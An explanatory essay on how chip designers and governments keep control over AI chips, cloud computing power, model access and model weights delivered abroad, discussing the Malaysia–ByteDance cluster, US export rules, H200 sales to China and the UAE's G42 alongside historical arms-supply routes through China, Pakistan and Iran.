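# How suppliers keep control of AI chips, computing power and model access delivered through other countries

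## Four forms of delivery and what each leaves in the supplier's hands

AI chips are the processors companies use to train and run large AI models. American firms design the most powerful ones, but much of the demand is abroad. The chips, the computing power they provide and the models that run on them often reach users through a middleman, through a third country or from a data centre under foreign law. The supplier is either a firm or the government that licenses it. Both may want to decide who uses the product and for what, and to cut off users who break the terms. How much control they keep depends on what they hand over and to whom.

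### One chain, from Taiwan to Malaysia

Nvidia, in California, designs the B200 chip, and TSMC makes it in Taiwan. In 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported a plan to put about 36,000 of these chips in Malaysia. Aivres, which builds servers around Nvidia chips, would supply them to Aolani Cloud, a firm based in Singapore. Aolani would own and run the machines and resell their computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, the hardware would cost around $2.5 billion, and Aolani was operating about $100 million worth at the time.

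US rules bar Nvidia from selling the B200 into China. Nvidia held that the rules deliberately let companies build clouds outside the restricted countries, and Aolani had been leasing older Nvidia chips, H100s, to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025. In November 2026, the US government began requiring licences for advanced chips bound for Malaysia and for large-scale remote use by Chinese-owned companies. Five banks stopped work on a US$480 million loan they had been considering for Aolani's chips, and some bankers called the loan dead, Bloomberg reported in The Straits Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China's ByteDance*.

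Each party in this chain can physically do something different:

- Nvidia, the supplier, decides who gets chips at all. Its own staff vet every cloud partner before hardware ships, including hardware that goes through a server maker. Once the servers stand in Malaysia, Nvidia has no hands on them.
- The United States is the home state, the state whose law binds the supplier. It can refuse a licence, fine a company or indict a person. It cannot send police into a Malaysian data centre.
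- Aivres and Aolani are both intermediaries, but Aivres has the servers only until delivery. Aolani, as owner and operator, has more physical power than any other company in the chain: it can disconnect ByteDance, rent the machines to someone else, or load them onto a truck.
- A transit state is any state whose territory the crates cross on their way to the user. Its customs officers can open a crate and hold it, though only while it is on their soil. US officials have suspected smugglers of using Malaysia itself in this way, as a stop on the road to China.
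- Malaysia is here the host state, where the equipment runs. Its police can enter the building, its courts can order Aolani to stop serving a customer or to go on serving one, and its government can seize the servers.
- ByteDance, the end user, sends in programs and data over a network and copies the results out. Aolani's customers neither own the chips nor have any claim on them, the company says in The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*.

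The party with the most physical control over the chips may know very little about who uses them. After the US rule took effect, Malaysia's trade ministry still had no details from operators about their customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Some operators may not know either. In a colocation centre, tenants bring their own machines and the landlord provides only the building, power and cooling, so the landlord often cannot tell who ultimately uses the machines. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) relays a New York Times report of one such arrangement, in which a firm called Speedmatrix allegedly ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba inside a data centre of the Malaysian group YTL. If the report is right, one company provided the building, another ran the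 chips and a third used them. Malaysian agencies were still checking Speedmatrix's case in late November.

### The forms compared

ByteDance would get computing power from Aolani. A customer can instead buy the chips, send questions to a model that another company runs, or get a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The table shows what the supplier still controls in each case. Its speeds are rough and assume the chips have no built-in remote shut-off.

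| Form of delivery | What the supplier can still see | What it can stop | How fast | What the recipient keeps after a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold outright | Its own sales records and what the buyer reports; after a resale, often nothing | New chips, repairs, software updates | Days for the next shipment; months or years before installed machines suffer | The chips, in working order |
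| Computing power rented from a data centre abroad | Accounts, hours, number of chips and network traffic, if the supplier runs the centre; much less if it only sold the chips | Further use of the machines | Minutes if the supplier runs the centre; weeks or months if it must act through an independent operator | Any data, code and trained models it has copied out |
| Model access over a network | Accounts, and the requests and answers themselves where the contract allows | Every further answer | Minutes for a direct customer; longer through a reseller | Past answers and whatever it built from them, but not the model |
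| Copied weights | Nothing, unless the recipient reports | Later versions and support | No technical means; a lawsuit takes months or years | The model, for as long as it has chips to run it on |

A sale gives the supplier the least control over equipment already delivered. If Nvidia cuts off a buyer, the buyer loses its next order and over time will miss repairs and updates, but its data centre at first keeps working as before.

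With rented computing power, the supplier's control depends mostly on who runs the data centre. An American cloud company that runs its own data centre in Malaysia can close an account remotely, unless a local court forbids it. Nvidia could not close ByteDance's account at Aolani. It would have to put pressure on Aolani, and the US government is one step further removed. Control over the machines also cannot take back a model once its weights have been copied. A developer may need thousands of chips for months to train a model, but the finished weights fit on a few disks. If ByteDance trains a model in Malaysia and copies the weights home, cutting off its access later would keep it from training its next model there, but it would still have the one it copied.

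Model access leaves the supplier with the most control. The model stays on machines controlled by the supplier or a cloud company working for it, and the supplier can refuse any new request. The customer keeps the answers it has already received, however, and can use them to train its own model to imitate the supplier's. Model access is also the most precarious arrangement for the customer, since a hospital or ministry that has built its work around somebody else's model can lose access in an afternoon. This gives a foreign government a good reason to ask for chips or weights instead, even if it has no intention of evading any rules.

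A developer that gives model weights to one customer under contract cannot easily take them back, but it knows who has them, can sue for breach, and can withhold the next version. It loses these controls when it publishes the weights openly. Anyone can download the file and pass it on, and no list of holders exists. Removing the file from the original website does not affect existing copies, and the developer cannot enforce new licence terms against people it cannot find. It also has no account to close or delivery to halt. The only remaining control is over the chips needed to run the model, and that control is weak for any model small enough to run on ordinary hardware.

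The US government's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, with a presumption that officials would refuse, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The rule covered only closed weights, meaning weights the developer had not published. The government never enforced it and removed the category for weights in November 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

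### Law that follows the goods

A supplier has four ways to control a product that has left its possession or is about to: laws that continue to apply to the goods, custody of the route, technical features, and the recipient's dependence on further supply. The United States relies most on law.

The law in question, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), still applies after a sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, enforces it. If Aolani shipped its servers from Malaysia to Indonesia, that would be a re-export, a movement from one foreign country to another, and the US would still claim the right to license it. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* lists the grounds for such claims. The EAR cover everything of US origin, everything that leaves the US, and foreign-made goods with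 enough American content, generally 25 per cent by this account, or 10 per cent for countries under sanctions.

The remaining ground for US authority is the foreign direct product rule, which matters most for chips made in Taiwan. Under it, the US claims authority over goods that foreigners make abroad with American technology, even if the goods contain no American parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets two tests for advanced chips. The product test requires that the chip be of a listed kind, and that it either result directly from listed technology or software subject to the EAR or come from a plant where a major component results from such American technology. A "major component" is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so a single machine can be enough. Under the destination test, as of the November 2024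 version, the rule applied only if the seller knew that the chip was going to one of a list of countries, or to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

Malaysia was not on that list, so a Taiwanese-made chip bound for a Malaysian-owned data centre could fall outside the rule, though one of the other grounds might still have covered it. In January 2025 BIS widened the destination test to the whole world (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China*, 2025), and the rule of November 2026 kept it that way (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). US law applies to any chip that falls under the EAR, but whether anyone needs a licence depends on the kind of chip, the destination, the end user and the end use. Until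 November 2026, exports of Nvidia's AI chips to Malaysia typically needed no licence, even though they were under US law.

BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip does per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying by bit length puts operations of different lengths on the same scale. The H100 does roughly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The 2026 remote-access rule applies above a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 750 H100s, according to TechCrunch as cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Aolani's 36,000 B200s would have a combined TPP of 576 million, 48 times the threshold, even if the B200 were no faster than the H100.

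End use is what an item is used for, as distinct from who uses it (the end user) and where. A university and an arms laboratory can run the same chip in the same building. Diversion is any movement of an item, or of its use, to a place or person that the licence does not allow. In the familiar kind, the chips themselves are shipped elsewhere. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) that some parties rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them. Use can also be diverted while the chip stays in place. BIS now counts a switch from a permitted to a prohibited end use as a "transfer (in-country)" that needs its approval, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An operator that takes on a tenant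 with a prohibited end use can therefore need a licence for chips it has already installed lawfully.

This reach is very long on paper, but in practice it weakens with each resale. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does unless they have "knowledge" that it means to divert the chips, according to Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, though they must follow up warning signs and must not avoid finding out. The foreign reseller is liable too. BIS can fine it on its own, but to put a person on trial the Justice Department usually needs another state to arrest and extradite them, and tracing chips through a foreign company's books may be impractical without that state's cooperation.

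So the law works best where the host state supports it. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia has drawn nearly US$100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and that Johari said operators should comply with the new rule two days after Washington announced it. Washington had given him a reason to say so by threatening, in the text of the rule, import restrictions and tighter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026).

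### Custody, technical features and further supply

Custody is the simplest form of control, because whoever holds the chips decides where they go. A chip designer gives it up early. Nvidia sells some chips directly to end customers, but others go through server makers such as Dell and Super Micro, or through a few large distributors, which sell mostly to small resellers scattered around the world. Each handover passes the chips to a company the designer knows less well.

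A country that chips pass through can provide some of the control that the supplier lacks. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit for anyone who exports, transships or transits high-performance AI chips of US origin, and 30 days' notice for items not already on its list of strategic goods, according to Profit's *Malaysia imposes trade permit rule on U.S.-made AI chip exports* (2025). This gives Malaysian officials legal grounds to stop shipments that no American could stop. The rule does not prevent a customer in Beijing from renting chips that stay in Malaysia.

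Suppliers can keep some control through technical features built into the product. A chip can help to verify its own location, software can require a valid key to start, and a designer could in principle make a chip that can be switched off remotely. These features don't depend on the cooperation of customs officers, but they must be in place before delivery, and the recipient then has the device on its own premises and time to study it. The law can add to this control. Since December 2024, BIS has treated a commercial software licence key as a new export of the software it unlocks. If a product needs a new key every year, the US government can decide each year whether to allow that export, long after the original sale.

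Dependence on further supply is the leverage a supplier has left once the chips have arrived, if it cannot switch them off. The recipient still wants the next generation of chips, spare parts and software updates. Nvidia used this leverage in November 2026. Dell and Supermicro, on its instruction, told customers in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia that shipments had stopped, according to Sözcü's *Nvidia'dan kriz yaratacak hamle*, a Turkish summary of Financial Times reporting. The installed machines kept running, but the banks' retreat from Aolani's loan shows how much a young cloud company's business can depend on chips it does not yet have. Nvidia had earlier told its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49 per cent of new business. It does not own those partners or their data centres, so its obvious sanction against one that ignores the cap is to stop selling to it.

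The US government relies on the same dependence. Its November rule gives data centres that already provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese-owned companies 90 days to obtain a licence, and those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The threat is serious for an operator that plans to expand, but much weaker if the operator already has all the chips it wants or has found another seller.

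## Choosing a route and an intermediary: lessons from wartime supply

A chip supplier that delivers through another company or country depends on people it does not command. Governments have long had the same problem when arming an ally across another country's territory. From 1965 the Soviet Union sent arms to North Vietnam by rail across China, its rival for influence in Hanoi. In the 1980s the United States armed Afghan fighters through Pakistan, a friendly state with its own plans for Afghanistan. The comparison with chips isn't exact, since a stolen AI chip, unlike a stolen rifle, needs a server, power and cooling to work. But the carrier is in much the same position, because it holds the goods while the supplier is far away.

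### Soviet arms across China

The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, visited Hanoi from 6 to 10 February 1965, as American bombing of North Vietnam was beginning, and offered military aid, particularly for air defence. The Soviet Union had no border with Vietnam, so it could send the arms either by sea or, with China's consent, by air or rail across China.

The most detailed account from the time is *The Sino-Soviet Dispute on Aid to North Vietnam (1965-1968)*, by the CIA analyst Harry Gelman. He drew on secret letters between the Soviet and Chinese communist parties and on what their diplomats told others. Each government was trying to discredit the other, so he often had to guess which of two stories was closer to the truth.

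Kosygin also stopped in Beijing, where Chinese leaders promised to help move the goods. On 25 February the Soviet government asked China for an air corridor to fly equipment and technicians to Vietnam in a mass flight of transport planes. China refused three days later. The Soviets also sought air bases in south China that February, according to the CIA's *The 1965 Sino-Soviet-Vietnamese Controversy Over Soviet Military Aid to North Vietnam* (1965). China did not give them the bases, but later that year, when bombing threatened North Vietnam's airfields, it offered to shelter North Vietnamese fighter planes at its own.

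That left the railway. Talks over the terms took all of March, and no Soviet arms moved in the meantime. On 30 March 1965 the two governments signed an agreement for about two years, with these main terms:

- China would carry military goods free of charge. It decided for itself what counted as military, and the Soviet Union paid for the transport of everything else.
- The agreement listed the kinds of weapon China would carry. It also set a maximum tonnage, and a number of freight cars, for each month, quarter and year.
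- Soviet officials had to file a transport plan for each shipment at least 30 days before it reached China.

China had therefore agreed to carry only the Soviet aid on the list. If Soviet and North Vietnamese leaders agreed on a new kind of weapon, the list needed a supplement, which Chinese officials would not sign until they had asked Hanoi themselves whether it wanted the weapon. Gelman thinks Chinese officials used these conversations to talk Hanoi out of some of the Soviet aid.

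China also insisted on inspecting everything. Soviet railways use a wider track than Chinese ones, so every load had to change trains. On the main line, loads changed trains at the border. On the line through Mongolia, they did so some 200 miles inside China until September 1965, when China moved the transfer point to the border. Gelman suspects China did this partly so that it could inspect Soviet arms before they got that far into the country. The Soviet party complained that inspectors were opening every crate and dismantling every weapon. An East German official said in 1968 that inspection took two days and had earlier taken longer. Two days added little to a rail journey that lasted weeks, according to Time's *North Viet Nam*, and ended with another change of trains at the Vietnamese border.

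The information China gained from the inspections probably mattered more than the delay. China knew exactly which weapons the Soviet Union was sending by rail, while Soviet officials did not know as much about Chinese aid. Chinese diplomats could tell Hanoi that the Soviet equipment was obsolete, and Chinese engineers could study anything new. Gelman thinks this probably influenced what the Soviet Union chose to send, which would mean that China affected the supply before any train left. However, he thinks fear of how North Vietnam might use certain weapons mattered more.

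It also influenced who could travel. The Soviet Union wanted to send crews to operate North Vietnam's first anti-aircraft missiles. Chinese officials, who put the offer at 4,000 men, objected, and Hanoi at first declined the crews. Work on the missile sites then lasted from late March until July, although Soviet engineers had shown elsewhere that they could build and equip such a site in a week or less. Hanoi changed its mind as the bombing got worse, and on 24 July Soviet crews shot down American aircraft with the missiles for the first time. Gelman infers the Chinese pressure from the slow pace of the work and from remarks by Soviet, Chinese and North Korean officials, so it is not certain. On his reading, China delayed North Vietnam's missile defence by about four months, mostly by pressing the recipient.

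In July the Soviet Union promised North Vietnam additional arms. Soviet shippers soon began to ignore the 30-day rule, and by the Chinese count 72 per cent of their freight in September arrived without a plan. China protested but apparently let through goods of the listed kinds. It held up one consignment of ten military workshops and forty anti-aircraft guns for several months, saying the agreement did not cover it. Chinese officials offered to release the guns in return for a special exchange of letters. Gelman points out that accepting this could have let China impose a new requirement on shipments the agreement already covered. The guns went through by about the end of the year.

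The Soviet Union often could not tell obstruction from congestion. In February 1966 Chinese officials told East European ambassadors that bombing had damaged the railways in North Vietnam, so only their countries' military goods could still go by rail and economic aid would have to go by sea. The damage was real, but the announcement came about a week after an angry letter from the Chinese party to the Polish one, and Gelman doubts that this was a coincidence. The Soviet Union had asked China to set aside 1,730 freight cars for the first quarter of 1966 but sent only 556 carloads. Beijing publicised this as a Soviet failure, although it knew about the state of the Vietnamese railways.

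#### A new custodian at the border

In August 1966, Soviet negotiators tried and failed to get better terms from China. By October, North Vietnamese officials had taken over responsibility for the military shipments at the Soviet-Chinese border. Giving the recipient this role made sense because China found it awkward to accuse North Vietnam of anything or to refuse it openly. Having Vietnamese staff at the border would also have made it easier to settle Soviet suspicions that Chinese inspectors were removing parts.

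The new system worked for the rest of 1966, but a much bigger dispute followed. From 26 January to 11 February 1967, crowds besieged the Soviet embassy in Beijing, whose staff arranged the transit. An official from the Soviet bloc claimed that China had held a transport of more than 300 rail cars for several weeks. The North Vietnamese custodians could watch the crates but had no control over Chinese trains. Gelman conjectures that China was warning Hanoi against peace talks with the United States. He relies largely on timing, since the siege ended the day after Hanoi received an offer from President Johnson that it was about to reject.

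In March 1967 China renewed the agreement with a ceiling of 9,000 to 10,000 tons of military freight a month, about a third of what the Soviet Union said it wanted to send. According to a secret Soviet party document, North Vietnam needed more than 30,000 tons a month. The Soviet party wrote that document for other communist parties as part of its case against China, and Gelman allows that limited railway capacity may explain some of the gap.

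After that, the main obstacle to deliveries was disorder in China, which can disrupt supply even when the carrier is willing to deliver. During the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against his opponents in the party, rival groups of Red Guards fought each other in southern China and raided arms trains. The Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, said in September 1967 that the Red Guards had returned most of what they took. It is unclear whether any of it was Soviet. That same month, China delayed trainloads of Soviet missiles for nearly four weeks. The Soviet party saw this as obstruction, but Gelman thinks it more likely that Chinese officials feared another raid. In May 1968, Zhou complained that traffic through the junction at Liuzhou, on the way to Vietnam, was at a standstill.

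The Soviet Union had a second route, by ship to Haiphong, and sent much of its economic aid that way. The sea route was a poor way to send weapons because a Soviet arms ship might have met an American blockade, and Soviet leaders had already backed down before one in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The United States eventually mined Haiphong harbour in 1972. China understood the weakness of the sea route, which is why the Soviet Union kept accepting terms it disliked.

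Most of the arms seem to have eventually arrived. Gelman found no convincing evidence of deliberate obstruction on the railway after April 1967, even when Hanoi opened talks with the United States in 1968 against Chinese wishes. China's position on the railway let it slow, limit and study the aid, but not dictate North Vietnamese policy.

### American arms through Pakistan

Soviet officials at least knew what they had loaded and who was supposed to receive it. The CIA gave up knowing the intended recipients when it armed the Afghan resistance after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979. It bought the arms and delivered them to Pakistan, where the military's intelligence service, Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), took them over, stored them and moved them towards the border. ISI then handed them to seven Afghan parties based in Peshawar, which passed them to commanders inside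 Afghanistan.

The CIA bought the first weapons from China, Egypt and Pakistan and rarely dealt with the fighters directly, according to US Foreign Policy Perspective's *Soviet Union (target: Afghanistan) 1979-91*. Both choices helped to hide the American role, but they also meant that nearly everything the CIA knew about deliveries came from people with a stake in what it believed.

Pakistan decided which Afghan rebel groups got the weapons. The newspaper columnists Jack Anderson and Dale Van Atta, in *Afghan Rebel Aid Enriches Generals*, described a secret directorate of five top Pakistani officials, with no American among them, who made the allocations. Pakistan's ruler, General Zia ul-Haq, preferred militant Islamist parties, and Gulbuddin Hekmatyar's Hizb-i Islami received an especially large share. Other groups got less, whatever their record in the fighting. The United States was therefore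 paying to strengthen Afghan political parties that another government had chosen. After the Soviet withdrawal, Hekmatyar's forces shelled Kabul in a war against other Afghan factions, and he later became an enemy of the United States.

Pakistan also had its own price, which the United States paid openly. Lumen Learning's *The United States and the Mujahideen* reports an aid package of $3.2 billion for 1981 to 1987, half economic and half military, and another of $4.2 billion for the following six years. The United States also sold Pakistan 40 F-16 fighters for $1.2 billion. Pakistan wanted the aircraft for its own defence, since they were of little use to guerrillas in the Afghan mountains.

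#### How much went missing

Nobody produced a reliable figure for the share of arms that never reached the battlefront. Reports by the CIA and the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service, put it at 20 to 30 per cent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The CIA's Leaking Pipeline*, and others in the intelligence community thought it was far higher. MERIP, a magazine on the Middle East that was critical of American policy, cited estimates as high as 80 per cent for arms and aid together. The press report *Arms for Rebels Siphoned Off* found that almost all people in Pakistan alleged corruption, but their estimates varied widely and they had little hard information.

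Some of this spread comes from counting different things. Estimates of theft, of arms not yet used and of arms in the wrong hands could all differ and still be right. Pakistani soldiers stole and sold weapons, which one Reagan administration official called "a kind of commission" for the use of their territory. The Pakistani military also allegedly kept whole batches for itself. Afghan parties sold some weapons and hid others, according to Time's *Pakistan*, at a time when Congress was secretly providing $470 million a year. Some of the weapons that party leaders sold might have reached other fighters at the front, and some of those hidden might have been a sensible reserve.

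The total amount sent is also uncertain, so estimates of the percentage lost don't mean much. Anderson and Van Atta put spending on arms at $3 billion, half of it from American taxpayers. Lumen Learning puts the American contribution at more than $20 billion, which is hard to reconcile with a figure of $470 million for one of the bigger years.

The CIA could judge the overall effect of the supplies better than it could track individual shipments. Its partly declassified study, *The Insurgent Supply Network in Afghanistan*, put the number of armed insurgents at 150,000 or more, up from between 50,000 and 100,000 at the time of the invasion, and judged them better armed than at any time since the invasion. This helps to explain why the United States tolerated the losses. It wanted to make the occupation expensive, and a pipeline that lost a third of its contents could still do that. It also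 had no other practical route. Afghanistan's other neighbours were the Soviet Union itself, Iran, whose government was hostile to the United States, and China, whose short border with Afghanistan ran through very high mountains.

I think the Afghan figures are easiest to misuse when applied to export controls, which are meant to keep goods away from a rival. A supplier that wants enough goods to reach a friend can accept a 20 per cent loss, but one enforcing export controls has to ask who received that 20 per cent.

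#### The Stinger missiles

The CIA ran into this second problem with the Stinger, a shoulder-fired American anti-aircraft missile that it began supplying in 1986. It sent about 2,300, according to the popular history site Rare Historical Photos. The missiles were evidence of American involvement, and any that left Afghanistan could have been used to shoot down an airliner.

During the war, the United States mostly wanted the missiles used. After the Soviet withdrawal in 1989 it wanted the unused ones back, and the CIA spent much of the 1990s trying to buy them. It recovered some and never accounted for others. By then the holders knew how much the United States valued the missiles, and it had little else to offer or to threaten them with. A supplier that may want its goods back should arrange their return while the recipient still needs the next delivery.

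### Holding the route: Iran from 1941

A supplier can also take control of the route. Britain and the Soviet Union invaded Iran in August 1941, partly to open a way to supply the retreating Soviet army. British and later American troops ran the Gulf ports and the railway up to Tehran, and Soviet troops ran the line from there, so Iranian officials could not hold up trains to demand better terms. More than four million tons of supplies had passed through Iran by the end of the war.

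The Allies had to occupy a country to achieve this, and Soviet troops stayed past their agreed departure date in 1946. A chip company cannot occupy a country. The closest it can come is to own and staff its data centre abroad, which removes the commercial intermediary but not the host state.

### Nvidia's H200: through the United States first

In 2026 the United States found a much cheaper way to put part of a route under its own control. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which is similar to the H100 but has more and faster memory, to approved customers in China. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so shipments to China would not normally pass through the United States, but licensed shipments do under the rule that took effect on 15 January 2026.

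The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) achieves this through a detail of licensing. Officials had until then presumed that they would refuse any application to send such chips to China. The rule replaces that presumption with a case-by-case decision, but only for exports from the United States. If Nvidia applied to ship H200s directly from Taiwan, BIS would still presume refusal. An exporter that wants the better treatment also has to meet these conditions:

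- The chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and it must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out.
- Exports of that chip to China and Macau may add up to no more than half of the processing performance shipped to American customers for use at home. They may not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers would otherwise use.
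- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test every shipment there, to confirm that the chips perform as the application says and no better. It can test a sample.
- The exporter must describe the buyer's customer checks and physical security, and must certify that no military or blacklisted user will get the chips or use them remotely. It must also list the intended remote users from China and seven other places.
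- If the buyer rents out the computing power, it may not pass on model weights trained on the chips to users missing from the licence, unless BIS agrees.

The 25 per cent charge comes from a separate presidential proclamation, which puts a tariff on imports of covered chips meant for customers outside the United States (Mayer Brown, 2026). Because a Taiwanese-made chip has to enter the United States for its test, Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) concludes that the tariff would presumably apply on entry.

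The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government needed the chips to be imported first if it wanted a share of the sale. Testing their performance does not require bringing them to the United States, and BIS could presumably have accredited a laboratory in Taiwan. The detour does give the United States some control, because officials can stop a shipment, count the chips that leave, and check that Nvidia has not substituted faster ones. But officials can do this only before the chips leave the United States. Once the chips are in China, BIS depends on the buyer's word about who is using them, unless it has some other way to check.

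#### How many chips got through

By May 2026 the US government had cleared ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that the companies pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government. One reported Chinese worry was that chips passing through American territory might arrive with hidden vulnerabilities. The Soviet Union had suspected Chinese inspectors of something similar. A recipient may be alarmed by a stop that reassures the supplier, and in this case the recipient's government ultimately decided whether the chips were delivered.

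Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that the first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. But most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites two people's estimate that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there in November. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Beijing was reluctant to let them rely more heavily on American chips while China was building its own.

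Nvidia's accounts allow a rough check of the stockpile estimate. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that Hopper includes the H200 but is not limited to it. CNA's report puts a server with eight H200s at about $900,000 on China's unofficial market, roughly three times its price a year before. At the earlier price, each chip would have cost about $37,500, including its share of the server, and $2.4 billion would have bought around 64,000. The stockpile of 600,000 would be worth over $20 billion, so most of those chips were probably not in that quarter's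 sales. Nvidia may have booked them earlier or may still have owned them, or the estimate may be too high.

By late 2026, tens of thousands of licensed H200s had probably entered mainland China and several hundred thousand more were probably waiting just outside it, though nobody has published an official count. Three people told Reuters, in a report that CNA carried, that small quantities had also gone in through intermediaries and indirect routes. The unofficial price has tripled, so anyone with access to a warehouse in Hong Kong has a good reason to find such a route.

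### Questions for judging a route

A supplier should list every handover, including minor ones such as a change of trains or a week in a bonded warehouse, and identify who has custody at each stage and who could open, hold or sell the goods there. For chips, the list should cover the server maker, the freight company and the warehouse as well as the data centre. If the carrier is the main suspect, the supplier may want to put the recipient's own people in charge, as the Soviet Union did in 1966. With export controls this would often be the wrong fix, because the recipient may be the one who wants to divert the goods.

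Who chooses the recipients can matter more than who has custody of the goods. A trucking company that carries sealed crates to a named address has custody but very little discretion. A distributor or cloud operator that chooses its own customers is more like ISI, and customers will tend to cultivate whoever makes that choice. In the plan for Malaysia, the choice was Aolani's. If the supplier cares which customers are served, it has to name them in the contract or keep a veto, because an intermediary that only makes a general promise to follow the rules still chooses the customers.

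A supplier needs to know what the carrier wants besides its fee. China wanted influence in Hanoi and a look at Soviet weapons, and Pakistan wanted aircraft and a friendly government in Kabul. A carrier that mainly wants the trade to continue is safer, because diversion puts its income at risk. Malaysia, with its data-centre investment, seems closer to this kind. The supplier still has to consider the motives of the people who work for the carrier, because a warehouse manager may want a quick sale even if the government in Kuala Lumpur wants the investment.

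A supplier needs to know whether a second route can carry the same cargo in the same quantity. The port of Haiphong gave the Soviet Union an alternative for food and trucks but a doubtful one for missiles. A supplier with no usable alternative should expect the carrier to work this out and demand more in return. The recipient's alternatives matter as well. Chinese companies that could rent newer Nvidia chips in Malaysia had less reason to accept tested and taxed H200s. A strict route for one product therefore works better if the supplier has looked at the other ways the recipient could get the same computing power.

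Chips are easier than rifles for a supplier to count at their destination without relying on the carrier. There are fewer of them, each is expensive, and each can carry an identity that is hard to forge. A supplier could in principle know which of 10,000 chips are running in the building where they belong, whereas the CIA never had comparable information about its arms in Afghanistan. The supplier needs to secure the right to check before the first shipment, while the buyer is still waiting for the chips.

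## Setting conditions for a host country: American chips in the United Arab Emirates

An export licence lets the home state write down its conditions while the buyer is still waiting for the chips. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United States has at various times asked for most of what a licensing office can ask for:

- A limited volume makes the buyer come back. A company that wants 100,000 chips and has permission for 35,000 must apply again, and officials can look at what it did with the first batch.
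- Naming the operator ties the permission to a company that officials have examined. If the chips go to the company next door, someone has broken the law even though nothing has left the country.
- A duty to report gives officials something to compare with other evidence. A false report is also an offence in itself, and usually easier to prove than smuggling.
- Excluding a rival's equipment keeps the rival's engineers out of the building. It also makes the buyer more dependent on the supplier that remains.
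- Reciprocal investment puts the recipient's money in the home state, within reach of its courts. The investor gains some influence there too.
- An expiry date changes who has to act. Without one, officials must decide to end the supply and defend that decision. With one, the supply ends unless they renew it.

Arms exporters have long set similar conditions, such as Switzerland's veto over re-exports. The combination of conditions for the UAE has changed with almost every agreement, and by July 2026 the United States had dropped some of the strictest ones.

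### G42 changes suppliers

G42 is the UAE's main AI company. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. G42 used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and owned a stake in ByteDance, which worried American officials who might have to approve chips for it. It gave up both in 2024, according to the cryptocurrency site CoinGape's summary of Bloomberg reporting, *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*.

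In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and a seat on the board. The two companies also gave the US and UAE governments assurances about security. Microsoft's director can see budgets and expansion plans that an export officer would have to ask for, and Microsoft has to obey American law. But Microsoft has a conflict of interest in monitoring G42, because its investment loses value if the US government stops the chip shipments. EnterpriseAM, a Middle Eastern business newsletter, counts Microsoft and another G42 investor, the private equity firm Silver Lake, among the UAE's sources of influence in Washington.

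By removing Huawei's equipment, G42 also gave up its obvious fallback. It could buy Chinese hardware again, but it would have to rewrite software for it and would probably lose its American supply. The US government therefore gained leverage over G42.

### Licences for American operators, then for G42

In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments agreed on a framework for AI cooperation and announced a data-centre campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. According to press reports at the time, the UAE could receive up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, about a fifth of them for G42 and most of the rest for American companies. The UAE promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as those it built at home. It had separately pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States.

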